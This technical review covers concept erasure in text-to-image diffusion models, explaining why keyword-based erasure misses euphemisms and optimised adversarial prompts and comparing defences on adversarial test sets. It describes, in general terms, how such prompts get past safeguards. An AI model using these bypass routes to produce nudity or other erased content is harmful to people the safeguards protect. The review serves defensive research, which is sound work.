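# Removing Implied Malicious Meaning from Prompts in Text-to-Image Models

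## How a prompt steers an image, and how it can imply what it does not say

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on large collections of captioned images from the internet, and the models learn to produce things that many developers would rather not distribute, such as nudity, gore, and the style of a living painter. Concept erasure changes the model, or the signal that the prompt feeds into it, so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) contrasts concept erasure with watermarking and forensic tracing, which help only after someone has made the image.

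Erasure tends to work on prompts that name the concept but fail on prompts that only evoke it. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the fact that most methods remove particular keywords, while people often express the same content through metaphor or association. A prompt that evokes the forbidden concept without naming it is called an implied prompt.

### From a sentence to 77 vectors

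Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, is still the usual test bed for erasure. Kim and Qi divide Stable Diffusion into three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and expands a latent back into an image. A denoising network, the U-Net, removes noise from the latent. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

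A tokeniser splits the prompt "a dog on a beach" into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed dictionary. The encoder always works on 77 positions, so the tokeniser adds a start-of-text token before them and an end-of-text token (EoT) after them, then fills the remaining 70 positions with more copies of EoT. The encoder looks up a vector for each number in a table and processes all 77 vectors together through a stack of transformer layers. The output is the prompt embedding, which has one vector per position. The image network receives only these vectors, not the words.

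The vectors enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Write $e$ for the prompt embedding and $\varphi(z_t)$ for the U-Net's features of the noisy latent $z_t$ at step $t$. Each layer computes

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,e, \qquad V = W_V\,e,$$

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

Every location in the image supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and every position in the prompt supplies a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The product of a query and a key scores how much that prompt position matters to that image location. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax converts each location's 77 scores into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the weighted sum of the 77 values. Only $W_K$ and $W_V$ act on the text, so they are an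 obvious place to intervene.

Generation starts from a latent of pure random noise, and over a few dozen steps the U-Net predicts the noise in the current latent and a sampler removes some of it, until the autoencoder can decode what is left into an image. At each step the U-Net predicts once with the prompt $y$ and once with an empty prompt $\emptyset$, and classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the two by a factor $\alpha$:

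$$\tilde\epsilon(z_t, y) = \epsilon(z_t, \emptyset) + \alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon(z_t, y) - \epsilon(z_t, \emptyset)\bigr).$$

The prompt affects the image mostly in the early steps of generation. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* that the image's overall shape forms in the first steps and its texture forms later. When they removed the prompt for the last 20 of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to version 1.4, the images hardly differed from those made with the prompt throughout (a similarity of 0.996, where 1 is the score of the unmodified images). Anything a prompt implies therefore has to reach the U-Net in the first steps to have much effect.

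### What each position carries

The lookup table gives "dog" a vector that means dog and "beach" a vector that means beach. The transformer layers then use self-attention, which mixes into each vector a weighted combination of the vectors at other positions. After several layers, each vector in the prompt embedding reflects a good part of the sentence, not just the word at its position.

How much of the prompt each word's vector reflects depends on the text encoder. CLIP applies a causal mask, so the vector at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones. In "a dog on a beach", the vector at "beach" contains information about the dog, but not the reverse. T5, a language model that newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use to encode text, has no such mask, so each vector can draw on the whole prompt. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects erasure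 with the prompt "a nude woman in a forest". Because "woman" and "forest" come after "nude", their vectors carry the concept even in CLIP. If an erasure method changes only the vector at "nude", the U-Net can still recover nudity from the other two. If the prompt were "a woman in a forest, nude", CLIP's vector at "woman" would not carry the concept, but T5's would.

Nothing precedes the start-of-text position, so under a causal mask its vector is identical for every prompt and cannot carry any meaning. Yi and colleagues found that it still receives more than 90% of the cross-attention weight in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they think it regulates how much weight is left for the other positions. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) also describe it as meaningless but indispensable in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It is a poor target for an edit because a change there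 disturbs the composition of every image.

The end-of-text token (EoT), by contrast, comes after every word, so it can draw on all of them. CLIP also has no padding mask to cut the filler positions off from the sentence, so the 70 filler copies of EoT in the dog prompt absorb the sentence's meaning too.

Yi and colleagues tested how much this matters using 3,000 pairs of prompts. They combined the words of one prompt with the end-of-text vectors of the other, then scored the images with three measures of text-image agreement. The images tended to match the prompt that had supplied the end-of-text vectors. In one example, the words "a brown chair" with the ending of "a blue bird" produced a bird with some brown in it. They suggest that an attribute such as colour can still come through from the word positions because it does not clash with the object that the end-of-text vectors have already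 fixed.

This is a slight worry for anyone who wants to erase nudity through EoT, since nudity is closer to an attribute of a person than to an object. Chen and colleagues ran a small relevant test. When they set the cross-attention weights of all EoT positions to zero for the prompt "a photo of woman without clothes" (and the same with "man"), the model drew clothed people. Leaving just one or two EoT positions active was enough to bring the nudity back. One simple prompt is thin evidence, but the result is what one would expect if the meaning of the whole phrase, as opposed to that of any single word, is encoded mostly in the EoT positions.

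Yu and colleagues masked parts of the prompt embedding and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Masking the words changed the image a great deal, while masking the same number of filler positions changed almost nothing. This may be partly because a short prompt has only a handful of words but dozens of filler positions. Masking a handful of fillers leaves dozens of near-copies in place, and Chen and colleagues found that one or two are enough. But Yu and colleagues also claim that the words hold the picture's content and the filler its style, which is hard to reconcile with a bird appearing when the word in the prompt is "chair". The swapping experiment has a larger and better-measured sample, whereas Yu and colleagues argue mostly from example images, so on present evidence EoT looks like the stronger carrier in this family of models.

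*STEDiff* (2026) reports that the filler vectors drift away from the first EoT vector, and drift faster when the prompt is complex, so they are not perfect copies of it. Findings about Stable Diffusion 1.4 also may not hold for other models. *Padding Tone* (2025) examined six other configurations by replacing either the words or the filler with blank filler vectors. Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL did not use the filler. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the filler also contributed nothing at the encoding stage, but the models then wrote information into those positions during generation, because their text vectors change along with the image.

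### Kinds of unsafe prompt

Suppose that the forbidden concept is nudity and the picture is of a man on a beach. A prompt can ask for it in at least five ways:

- It names the concept: "a nude man on a beach".
- It uses a synonym: "an unclothed man on a beach".
- It describes the concept literally, in words that are each harmless: "a man without clothes on a beach".
- It uses a euphemism or a metaphor: "a man in his birthday suit on a beach". With gore as the concept, "crimson bloomed across his shirt" would do the same.
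- It consists of optimised text. A program has searched for tokens that push the model towards the concept, and the result may be a string of word fragments and stray punctuation with no visible link to men, beaches or nudity.

A list of forbidden words catches the named concept, and a longer list catches most synonyms. A literal description such as "without clothes" is harder to catch, because both words are harmless and erasing either would damage many ordinary prompts. A euphemism such as "birthday suit" is harder still, because its individual words suggest a birthday and clothing. Only the whole phrase means nudity, and the encoder forms that meaning through self-attention.

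Optimised text works for a different reason. The U-Net responds to vectors, and text that makes no sense to a person can still produce vectors near those of a forbidden prompt. Kim and Qi note that even meaningless inputs can restore an erased concept. Chen and colleagues treat metaphors and optimised prompts together, as two forms of meaning "implicitly embedded" in the text. That is reasonable for a defence inside the model, since both arrive as vectors without a keyword. But anyone judging a defence should be able to tell them apart, because a person can understand a metaphor and object to it, while nobody can read an optimised prompt.

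The word "adversarial" describes a prompt's purpose, so it can apply to more than one kind of prompt on this list. An adversarial prompt is one that somebody wrote or optimised to make a safeguarded model produce the forbidden concept. A euphemism, for example, is adversarial if its writer meant to get past a safeguard, but merely an implied prompt if that is just how the writer talks.

Some prompts fit none of the five cases well because their elements are harmful only in combination. A glass of wine and a man driving a car are each harmless subjects, but a picture with both shows drink-driving. The harm lies in the relation between the parts, not in a euphemism or hidden synonym. Farashah and colleagues make a related point, that a whole sentence may define a concept without any specific token for it. They raise this as a difficulty for people who label concept words by hand, and do not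 test harm by combination as such.

### Content that nobody asked for

Some papers use "implicit concept" in a different sense. *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses it for content that the model generates even though the prompt does not specify it. The main example is the watermark, which Stable Diffusion sometimes adds to a portrait or a picture of furniture. Liu and colleagues found watermarks in 11% of the images in one of their tests. Across 1,000 samples, the correlation between the word "watermark" in the prompt and a watermark in the image was −0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their explanation is that the training data contained many watermarked images whose captions did not mention the watermark, so the model learned to draw watermarks without learning to connect them to the word.

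The wording of an implied prompt causes the unwanted content, so a suitable change to what the U-Net receives should remove it. Watermarks need a different remedy because the wording has next to no influence on them, which leaves no unsafe meaning in the prompt to map onto a safe one.

The two senses overlap. Liu and colleagues count unsafe images among their implicit concepts, and they observe that Stable Diffusion is more likely to produce them when the prompt mentions art and women. If the model responds to "a Renaissance painting of a woman" with a nude, a reasonable person could argue either that the prompt implied the nudity or that the model added it, and the image alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

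### The task as two requirements

Farashah and colleagues give a compact statement of what erasure should achieve. Let $M$ be the original model, $M'$ the edited one and $c$ the concept, and let $\phi_c(y)$ equal 1 if the image $y$ shows the concept and 0 if it does not. Let $\mathcal{P}_c$ be a distribution over prompts that make the original model show $c$. The concept risk of the edited model is the probability that such a prompt still yields the concept:

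$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{P}_c}(M') = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}_c}\bigl[\phi_c(M'(p))\bigr].$$

Erasure completeness requires this number to be small. Utility preservation requires $M'$ to behave as $M$ does on prompts unrelated to $c$.

This definition is useful because it sorts prompts by what the original model draws rather than by keywords, so $\mathcal{P}_c$ includes the euphemism and the string of fragments as well as the plain request. Kim and Qi's survey uses a looser definition, in which the prompt "includes the concept to be erased", and gives the example of a prompt that names an artist. A method could satisfy that reading and still fail on most of the list above.

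Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A model that returns a grey square for every prompt has a concept risk of zero, and an unedited model preserves everything. Farashah and colleagues argue that the two requirements also conflict in less extreme cases, because an aggressive edit affects the output for harmless prompts and a very cautious one leaves gaps that an attacker can use.

Neither requirement specifies what the edited model should draw in response to an unsafe prompt. Random noise would technically satisfy both. Most developers want more than that, so they choose an anchor prompt, which is a safe prompt with a similar context, and aim for the image it produces. Farashah and colleagues pair "a topless woman in garden" with the anchor "a woman in summer dress in garden", which keeps the woman and the garden.

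### Measures and test sets

Three numbers recur in nearly every paper on the subject. Attack success rate (ASR) estimates the concept risk on a finite set of $N$ test prompts:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\phi_c\bigl(M'(p_i)\bigr),$$

where $\hat\phi_c$ is an automatic detector that stands in for the true answer, so that ASR inherits whatever mistakes the detector makes. Lower is better for the defender. For nudity the detector is usually NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts and attaches a confidence to each. Chen and colleagues count an image as a failure if any such part scores above 0.45, whereas Farashah and colleagues set the bar at 0.6 for most of their tests. Kim and Qi call essentially the same quantity the "erasure success rate", which is confusing, since under their formula too a lower value means more successful erasure.

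The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network reduces each image to a feature vector, and FID measures how far apart the two clouds of vectors lie, from their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

Chen and colleagues compute FID between images from the edited model and images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, both generated from harmless captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A low FID means the edit has changed ordinary images little. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt by comparing their CLIP vectors. Higher is better, and the unedited model scores about 31 on COCO captions.

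Five sets of unsafe prompts are the usual tests. The table below lists the sizes Chen and colleagues used, and its last column gives the ASR they measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 before any erasure.

| Test set | Contents | Prompts | ASR before erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) | Real users' prompts in seven categories, among them violence, self-harm and sexual content | 4,703, of which 931 have the tag "sexual" | 34.69% (on the 931) |
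| MMA (MMA-Diffusion) | Adversarial prompts for nudity, optimised with a text encoder | 1,000 | 79.00% |
| P4D (Prompting4Debugging) | Adversarial prompts, optimised with access to the image model | 151 | 84.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Adversarial prompts for nudity, optimised with a text encoder | 79 | 59.49% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Adversarial prompts for nudity, optimised with access to the image model | 142 | 57.75% |

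Four of the five therefore consist of optimised text, which does not establish how far any of them tests implied meaning. Baseline ASRs also vary between papers. For the same unedited model, Farashah and colleagues report 93.20% on MMA and 98.13% on Ring-A-Bell, well above the figures in the table. An ASR after erasure is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline from the same paper.

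## Why erasing keywords misses implied meaning

In the first erasure methods, a developer supplies a word or short phrase for the concept, such as "nudity" or a painter's name, and the method changes the model's weights so that prompts using it produce harmless images. *VisualErase* (2026) still describes many existing methods as steering generation towards an alternative concept when the prompt contains text related to the target. This approach, called keyword erasure, has trouble with any prompt that conveys the concept without that wording.

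### What the early methods change

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), from 2023, fine-tunes one copy of the U-Net and keeps a frozen copy of the original to supply the training targets. It needs no images, only the concept's name $c$. The frozen copy predicts the noise in a latent once with the prompt $c$ and once with the empty prompt. The trained copy then learns to output, for the prompt $c$,

$$\epsilon^{*}(z_t,\emptyset) - s\,\bigl(\epsilon^{*}(z_t,c) - \epsilon^{*}(z_t,\emptyset)\bigr),$$

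where $\epsilon^{*}$ is the frozen copy's prediction and $s$ sets the strength. This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, so the prompt "nudity" now steers the image away from nudity. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) distinguishes two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts tied to particular wording, such as a painter's style. ESD-u trains the other layers and suits concepts such as nudity, which can turn up whatever the wording. Both versions learn from the name alone, and *CRCE* (2025) gives as ESD's key limitation that it takes no account of related concepts.

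*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad et al., 2023) introduced UCE, which requires no training. It computes new weights directly, using the closed-form solution to a least-squares problem. The edit changes the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ so that the vector for "nudity" yields the keys and values of an empty prompt, or the vector for a painter's name yields those of "art". The developer can also list concepts whose keys and values should stay the same. The edit takes less than a minute. When a name has several tokens, UCE edits the vector at the last one, which incorporates information from the others under CLIP's causal mask.

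*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is only partly a keyword method. It starts with the words around the target phrase. If the target is "airplane" and the neutral replacement is "sky", a closed-form edit gives each surrounding word the keys and values it would have had if the prompt had said "sky". *MACE* then trains a small add-on to the weights that weakens the U-Net's attention to the target phrase itself. Both steps still rely on prompts that contain the phrase.

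### A missing word and a spread meaning

Suppose that UCE has redirected "nudity" to the empty prompt, and a user types "a man in his birthday suit on a beach". The prompt does not contain the edited word, but the edit may still have some effect, because $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply every vector in the prompt embedding, and changing their output for one vector also changes it for others that point in a similar direction. A keyword edit can therefore catch a close synonym that nobody listed. However, the vectors for "birthday" and "suit" presumably have little in common with the vector for "nudity", so the edit leaves most of the prompt unaffected. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues more generally that erasure stays tied to the prompts used for it, and that prompts with a related meaning but different words can bring the concept back.

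In *ACE*, Carter (2025) considers the crudest version of keyword erasure, which finds the concept's tokens in the prompt and sets their keys and values to zero. He objects that this fails when a prompt invokes the concept indirectly. For example, a model that no longer responds to "firearm" might still draw a gun if the prompt describes a hand-held metal object that launches projectiles. This is an illustration, not a test result, but it is hard to see how zeroing the tokens of "firearm" could affect a prompt that doesn't contain them.

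The edit can also fail when the word is present, because self-attention has already carried its meaning to the later words and the end-of-text (EoT) positions. In 2024, Lu and colleagues replaced the vector at "puppy" in a prompt with the vector of the final EoT token, and the model still drew a puppy because the rest of the prompt had absorbed enough of the word's meaning. They call this leftover meaning residual information, and it is why MACE begins with the surrounding words.

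A longer list of words might help when the edited word is missing, but not when the word is already on the list and its meaning has spread to other positions.

### Evidence from the end-of-text positions

Chen and colleagues ran an attention-silencing test on the prompt "a photo of woman without clothes". The prompt contains no term for nudity, so the test is mostly relevant to prompts that lack an explicit keyword. The model drew a clothed woman only when they silenced every end-of-text position.

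A clothed woman is unsurprising here because, when the end-of-text positions no longer contribute, the U-Net still receives the vectors at "woman" and "clothes", and those two words alone suggest a clothed woman. The vector at "clothes" could have absorbed the earlier word "without", but evidently it did not absorb enough to matter. The test therefore suggests that the negation, which turns two harmless words into an unsafe phrase, reaches the image mainly through the end-of-text vectors. However, the test covers only one phrase, tried with "woman" and "man".

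Chen and colleagues' ablation is much larger. The first stage of TRCE, their method, is a closed-form edit like UCE's. They had GPT-4o list 20 synonyms for the concept and put each into 15 sentence templates, which gave 300 unsafe prompts to map onto safe ones. They then varied which vectors the edit changes. The table compares the results with those of the unedited model. The adversarial column is the mean over MMA, P4D, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk.

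| Vectors edited | ASR on I2P ("sexual") | Mean ASR, adversarial sets | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.69% | 70.06% | – | 30.97 |
| Keywords | 22.8% | 53.09% | 11.32 | 30.71 |
| First EoT | 5.05% | 9.79% | 11.94 | 30.69 |
| First EoT and keywords | 6.34% | 10.27% | 12.34 | 30.35 |

Editing the keywords removed about a third of the failures on I2P and a quarter of those on the adversarial sets, while editing the first end-of-text vector removed more than four fifths of both. Editing the keywords as well made the results slightly worse in every column.

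The caption of the paper's ablation table gives the preservation weight, which sets how strongly the edit protects harmless prompts, as 0.001, but the main text gives 0.01. The caption is probably a misprint, since the end-of-text row exactly matches what Chen and colleagues report elsewhere for 0.01. The discrepancy matters little because a lower weight makes the erasure stronger, so if the keyword edit did run at 0.001, it had an advantage and still performed worse.

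The end-of-text edit erased far more than the keyword edit even when the two did similar damage, as measured by FID. When Chen and colleagues doubled the preservation weight for the end-of-text edit, its FID fell to 11.57, close to the keyword edit's 11.32, and its ASR rose only to 7.20% on I2P and 13.52% on the adversarial sets. This mostly answers the objection that the keyword edit, which had the lowest FID, erased less because it was a weaker edit.

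Even so, the keyword row probably understates what keyword erasure can do. In the same paper, UCE left 8.16% on I2P and an average of 27.11% on the adversarial sets. Both results are much better than the keyword row's, but UCE did more damage (an FID of 13.64). The end-of-text edit beats UCE on all three numbers, but by a smaller margin than one would expect from the ablation alone. Measurements of UCE on MMA also vary widely, from 30.80% by Chen and colleagues to 75.50% by Farashah and colleagues.

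MACE's results are consistent with the ablation. Its mean over the four adversarial sets was 10.00%, close to that of the end-of-text edit, but its FID was higher, at 17.44. If meaning spreads, a method that deals with the surrounding words should beat UCE, and MACE does. However, MACE also differs from UCE in several other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Evidence from the annotated words

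Farashah and colleagues tested the same idea in the text encoder. Their method, TEA, retrains the encoder until the vectors of unsafe prompts resemble those of safe anchor prompts. It normally aligns the vectors at every position except the padding. For the ablation, they marked by hand the words that express the concept in every training prompt, then retrained the encoder, aligning only those words and keeping everything else the same.

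On MMA, the attack success rate (ASR) was 28.30% for the restricted version, 1.20% for the full version and 93.20% for the unedited model. On P4D, it was 6.99% for the restricted version and 2.21% for the full version. The restricted version did slightly better on harmless prompts, with a CLIP score of 30.88 against 30.65, which makes sense because it moves fewer vectors. Farashah and colleagues conclude that the concept can still reach the U-Net through any position left out of the alignment.

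Both versions left 0.00% on the third test set, Ring-A-Bell, which fits this account less well. Farashah and colleagues print three Ring-A-Bell prompts, all readable sentences, and each contains either "nudity" or "topless". These examples are for Stable Diffusion 3.5, whereas the ablation used version 1.4, so they are only a hint of what the set contains. If meaning that leaks from a named concept into its neighbours were the main problem, prompts like these should have defeated the restricted version too.

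One possible reason is that the encoder uses the same weights at every position. Retraining it to neutralise "nude" also changes the information that later positions receive from that word, so an edit aimed at one word can neutralise much of the sentence. Keyword erasure might then fail on MMA mostly when prompts contain none of the annotated words.

Chen and colleagues' ablation has the same ambiguity. Every prompt ends with an end-of-text token, so editing that token's vector helps both when the word is missing and when its meaning has spread. Separating the two causes would require reporting one ASR for test prompts that contain an edited word and another for those that don't, which neither paper does. The puppy experiment is the cleanest evidence that a word's meaning survives the loss of its own vector, but it only demonstrates the effect on a few prompts and does not measure it.

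### Literal phrases are not metaphors

The results support the idea that a prompt's meaning spreads across positions and collects at the end. These tests provide little evidence about metaphor, because "without clothes" is a literal description, "puppy" is a plain noun, and most of the adversarial prompts are optimised text.

I2P comes closest to testing implied meaning here, because real users wrote the prompts. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it as a set of prompts in which the target concept does not explicitly appear. On the 931 prompts tagged "sexual", Chen and colleagues' percentages correspond to about 323 images with nudity from the unedited model, 212 after the keyword edit and 47 after the end-of-text edit. The drop is encouraging, but some of those 323 images may result from euphemisms, others from an art-historical style, and others from the model's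 own tendency to depict women nude. A single percentage can't show which of these causes the edit addressed.

A metaphor can also cause harm only if the text encoder captures its implied meaning. If CLIP encodes "birthday suit" as a suit worn at a birthday, the image will be harmless and there is nothing to erase. If CLIP has learned the idiom, its meaning probably ends up in the end-of-text vector, as the meaning of "without clothes" seems to. An edit built from literal prompts would then remove the idiom's meaning only if the idiom's end-of-text vector is close to those of the literal prompts. This seems somewhat plausible, but none of the experiments above measured it.

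### Why a longer list does not solve it

A blacklist that filters incoming prompts can't be expanded much to cover implied malicious meaning, because the prompts that imply it contain mostly harmless words.

Used as a list of things to erase, more words do help at first. Chen and colleagues varied the number of synonyms behind their end-of-text edit:

| Synonyms | ASR on I2P ("sexual") | Mean ASR, adversarial sets | FID |
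|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.87% | 57.38% | 10.90 |
| 5 | 14.61% | 30.87% | 11.17 |
| 20 | 5.05% | 9.79% | 11.94 |
| 50 | 5.80% | 7.46% | 12.74 |

Going from one synonym to 20 improved the results greatly. Going from 20 to 50 brought a small gain on the adversarial sets, a slight loss on I2P, and more damage to harmless images. With a single synonym (the first row), the end-of-text edit did worse on the adversarial sets than the keyword edit did with the full set (57.38% against 53.09%). The choice of position therefore matters a great deal, but only when the edit is given enough different ways of expressing the concept.

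Erasing a very long list of concepts damages the whole model. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.32 to 30.08. With 500 artists it fell to 21.06 and FID rose from about 15 to 72.40, so the model had largely stopped following ordinary prompts. A list of synonyms might do less harm, or become damaging at a different length, because 500 artists are more varied than 500 ways of saying "nude".

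Common words pose a further problem because they have other uses. Lu and colleagues do not change the target phrase's own keys in their first step, to avoid harming unrelated concepts that share its words. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that remapping many keywords makes a model forget quickly, though their own keyword edit, with 20 synonyms, had the lowest FID in its table. Those synonyms were presumably words with mostly sexual meanings, whereas covering implied prompts would mean adding "suit" and "clothes", which are mostly used in other ways.

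## Writing the pairs of unsafe and safe prompts

Any method that maps unsafe prompts onto safe ones needs examples that pair an unsafe prompt with the safe prompt it should map to, called the anchor prompt. Some methods use these pairs to compute new cross-attention weights, while others use them to retrain the text encoder or to correct the prompt embedding during generation.

### What "similar in context" demands

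For the unsafe prompt "a nude man on a beach", an anchor with a similar context keeps the man, the beach and the style of the picture, and changes only the nudity. A method that learns to remove the difference between the two prompts should then leave beaches unchanged. If the anchor were "a bowl of fruit", the difference would also include the man and the beach.

Evidence from object erasure supports this. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) redirects the same concept to seven replacements: a synonym, two related concepts, a parent category ("dog" for "English springer"), two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. In all five groups of objects, a closely related replacement did the least damage to other concepts. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as the empty prompt.

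A replacement can also be too close to the target. Mapping "nude" to "unclothed", for example, would erase nothing. *SELECT* (2025) describes the right replacement, or anchor, as close enough to the target to avoid a large shift in meaning, but without the target's defining attributes. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) gives a language model similar rules for choosing an anchor. The anchor should be the target's direct parent category, or a clearly distinct alternative if there is no such parent. The image model must be able to draw it, and it must neither include nor imply the target. The last rule is hard to satisfy for nudity, because the natural parent of "nude person" is "person", which doesn't specify whether the person is clothed.

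*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) still uses one generic anchor, "dressed person", for every nudity prompt. This anchor is clearly safe, but it doesn't include a setting. That may be fine for editing the vector of a single word, but it is less suitable for editing the end-of-text vector. The end-of-text vector summarises the whole prompt, so a setting such as a beach would disappear along with the nudity.

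### Two recipes

Chen and colleagues built their 300 pairs by combining 20 synonyms with 15 sentence templates. They asked GPT-4o for the synonyms as entries for a content filter and borrowed the templates from MACE. For the anchors, they put an opposite concept into the same templates, such as "a person wearing clothes" for nudity. Both prompts in a pair share a template, so their context matches.

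If they used that one opposite throughout, as the description suggests, the 300 unsafe prompts share only 15 anchors. Farashah and colleagues instead used five anchors for each unsafe prompt. They had GPT-5.3 Instant write the anchors and the 50 unsafe prompts, which are short descriptions of scenes, for a total of 250 pairs. The anchors for "woman without clothes near window" include "woman standing by the window in a long dress" and "cozy scene of woman wrapped in a blanket".

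The difference in ratio makes sense given how the two methods use the pairs. Chen and colleagues' edit needs a specific target for each unsafe prompt and has to detect the concept in many wordings. Farashah and colleagues train a second network to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, and train the encoder to fool it, so the anchors only need to broadly represent safe prompts.

This is fortunate, because many of the anchors match their unsafe prompts only loosely. The anchor for the blanket scene omits the window. One anchor for "Nude woman standing in lake" describes an explorer in hiking clothes beside water, and another, "soft lakeshore reflection photo", has no person in it. A method that mapped each unsafe prompt to one specific anchor would presumably learn from that last pair to remove women from lake scenes.

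### How many examples are enough

Increasing the number of synonyms from one to 20 greatly improved Chen and colleagues' erasure, but increasing it to 50 mostly added damage to ordinary images (the CLIP score fell from 30.69 to 30.06).

The number of templates matters about as much:

| Templates | ASR on I2P ("sexual") | Mean ASR, adversarial sets | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.03% | 50.91% | 10.57 |
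| 5 | 16.65% | 32.33% | 11.18 |
| 10 | 7.30% | 16.97% | 11.49 |
| 15 | 5.05% | 9.79% | 11.94 |
| 30 | 5.48% | 9.82% | 12.34 |

Chen and colleagues normalised the calculation so that a longer list would not carry more weight. The improvement therefore comes from variety. The kind of variety doesn't seem to matter much. Five synonyms in 15 templates (75 prompts) left 14.61% on I2P and 30.87% on the adversarial sets, close to the results for 20 synonyms in five templates (100 prompts). One likely reason variety helps is that an end-of-text vector mixes the concept with its setting, so a developer who tries only one setting can't separate the two, however many synonyms the list contains.

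Chen and colleagues' results support their conclusion that a suitable number of examples improves erasure, but not their claim that it also improves preservation. FID worsens with every increase in the number of templates, from 10.57 with one to 12.34 with 30, and with every increase in the number of synonyms. Their choice of 20 synonyms and 15 templates looks like a reasonable compromise for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but there is no particular reason to expect the same numbers to suit another concept or encoder.

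### Anchors that only delete the concept

Most of Farashah and colleagues' anchors add something safe, such as a dress, a robe or a swimsuit. To test whether the addition matters, they built a second set by deleting words instead, so "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". The second set had the same size and pairing as the first but contained no words for clothing.

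Deletion worked nearly as well. ASR rose from 1.20% to 4.00% on MMA, or 28 more failures in 1,000 prompts, and by less than one percentage point on Ring-A-Bell and P4D. The CLIP score stayed at 30.65, and FID improved slightly.

Farashah and colleagues attribute the rise on MMA to anchors that remain ambiguous after the deletion, such as "a woman taking a bath". No word in that prompt refers to nudity, but people usually bathe without clothes, and the model has probably learned this from its training images. With such an anchor, the method treats a prompt likely to produce nudity as safe. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining without the ambiguous anchors. Words for clothing might also help in some way other than removing ambiguity.

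The result may not carry over to Chen and colleagues' method. Farashah and colleagues point out that their own method never requires a particular prompt to reach an anchor, whereas a closed-form edit maps the concept directly onto its anchor. If that anchor is ambiguous, the edited model should inherit the ambiguity.

### Looser pairs, and no pairs at all

Two other methods match their pairs less closely. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4 write ten captions for each concept, each containing the exact concept word and not a synonym. GPT-4 then rewrote each caption as a "very positive" statement with no trace of the harmful content, and the result could be the opposite of the original. Sun and colleagues call the rewrites very similar to the originals, but they did not instruct GPT-4 to keep the subject or the setting.

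This small, narrow set was enough to reduce the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found in images generated from the I2P prompts from 665 to 6. ActErase replaces activations inside the U-Net, so the captions are only needed to locate nudity in that network, and their exact wording probably matters less. The need for 20 synonyms may therefore be specific to text-side edits.

When Sun and colleagues erased several concepts at once, the model almost stopped generating people. They attribute this to the method replacing more activations with each extra concept. Loosely matched pairs might also contribute, because if GPT-4's positive statements often dropped the person from the scene, the difference between the two captions would include the person.

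Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) use no safe prompts in *CE-SDWV*. They had GPT-4 produce a vocabulary for the concept to be removed and a set of sentences about men and women, then inserted the vocabulary into the sentences. They encoded the sentences and kept the vectors at the vocabulary words and at the end-of-text positions, which came to 4,769 vectors for sexual content. They reduced these to five directions with a singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest directions that a set of vectors shares. The method removes the five directions from every vector of an incoming prompt. The image then depends on whatever is left, because there is no safe prompt to move the incoming one toward.

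With 50 vectors, Tu and colleagues' method reduced the number of exposed body parts NudeNet found on I2P from 743 for the unedited model to 93. With 4,000 vectors, the count was 87, but FID fell from 15.89 to 13.82. The first 50 vectors thus produced nearly all of the erasure, and the rest helped the method avoid removing other things by accident. In Chen and colleagues' recipe, by contrast, extra examples improved erasure but damaged ordinary images.

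### One pair from draft to final version

Suppose a developer wants to cover the euphemism "a man in his birthday suit on a beach" and needs an anchor. The drafts below are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers.

| Draft anchor | Problem |
|---|---|
| "dressed person" | It loses the man and the beach. |
| "a man on a beach" | It leaves his clothing open. Men on beaches are often bare-chested, and NudeNet has a class for that. |
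| "a man in a suit on a beach" | It is safe, but formal dress changes the style of the picture. |
| "a man in a linen shirt and trousers on a beach" | None that is obvious. |

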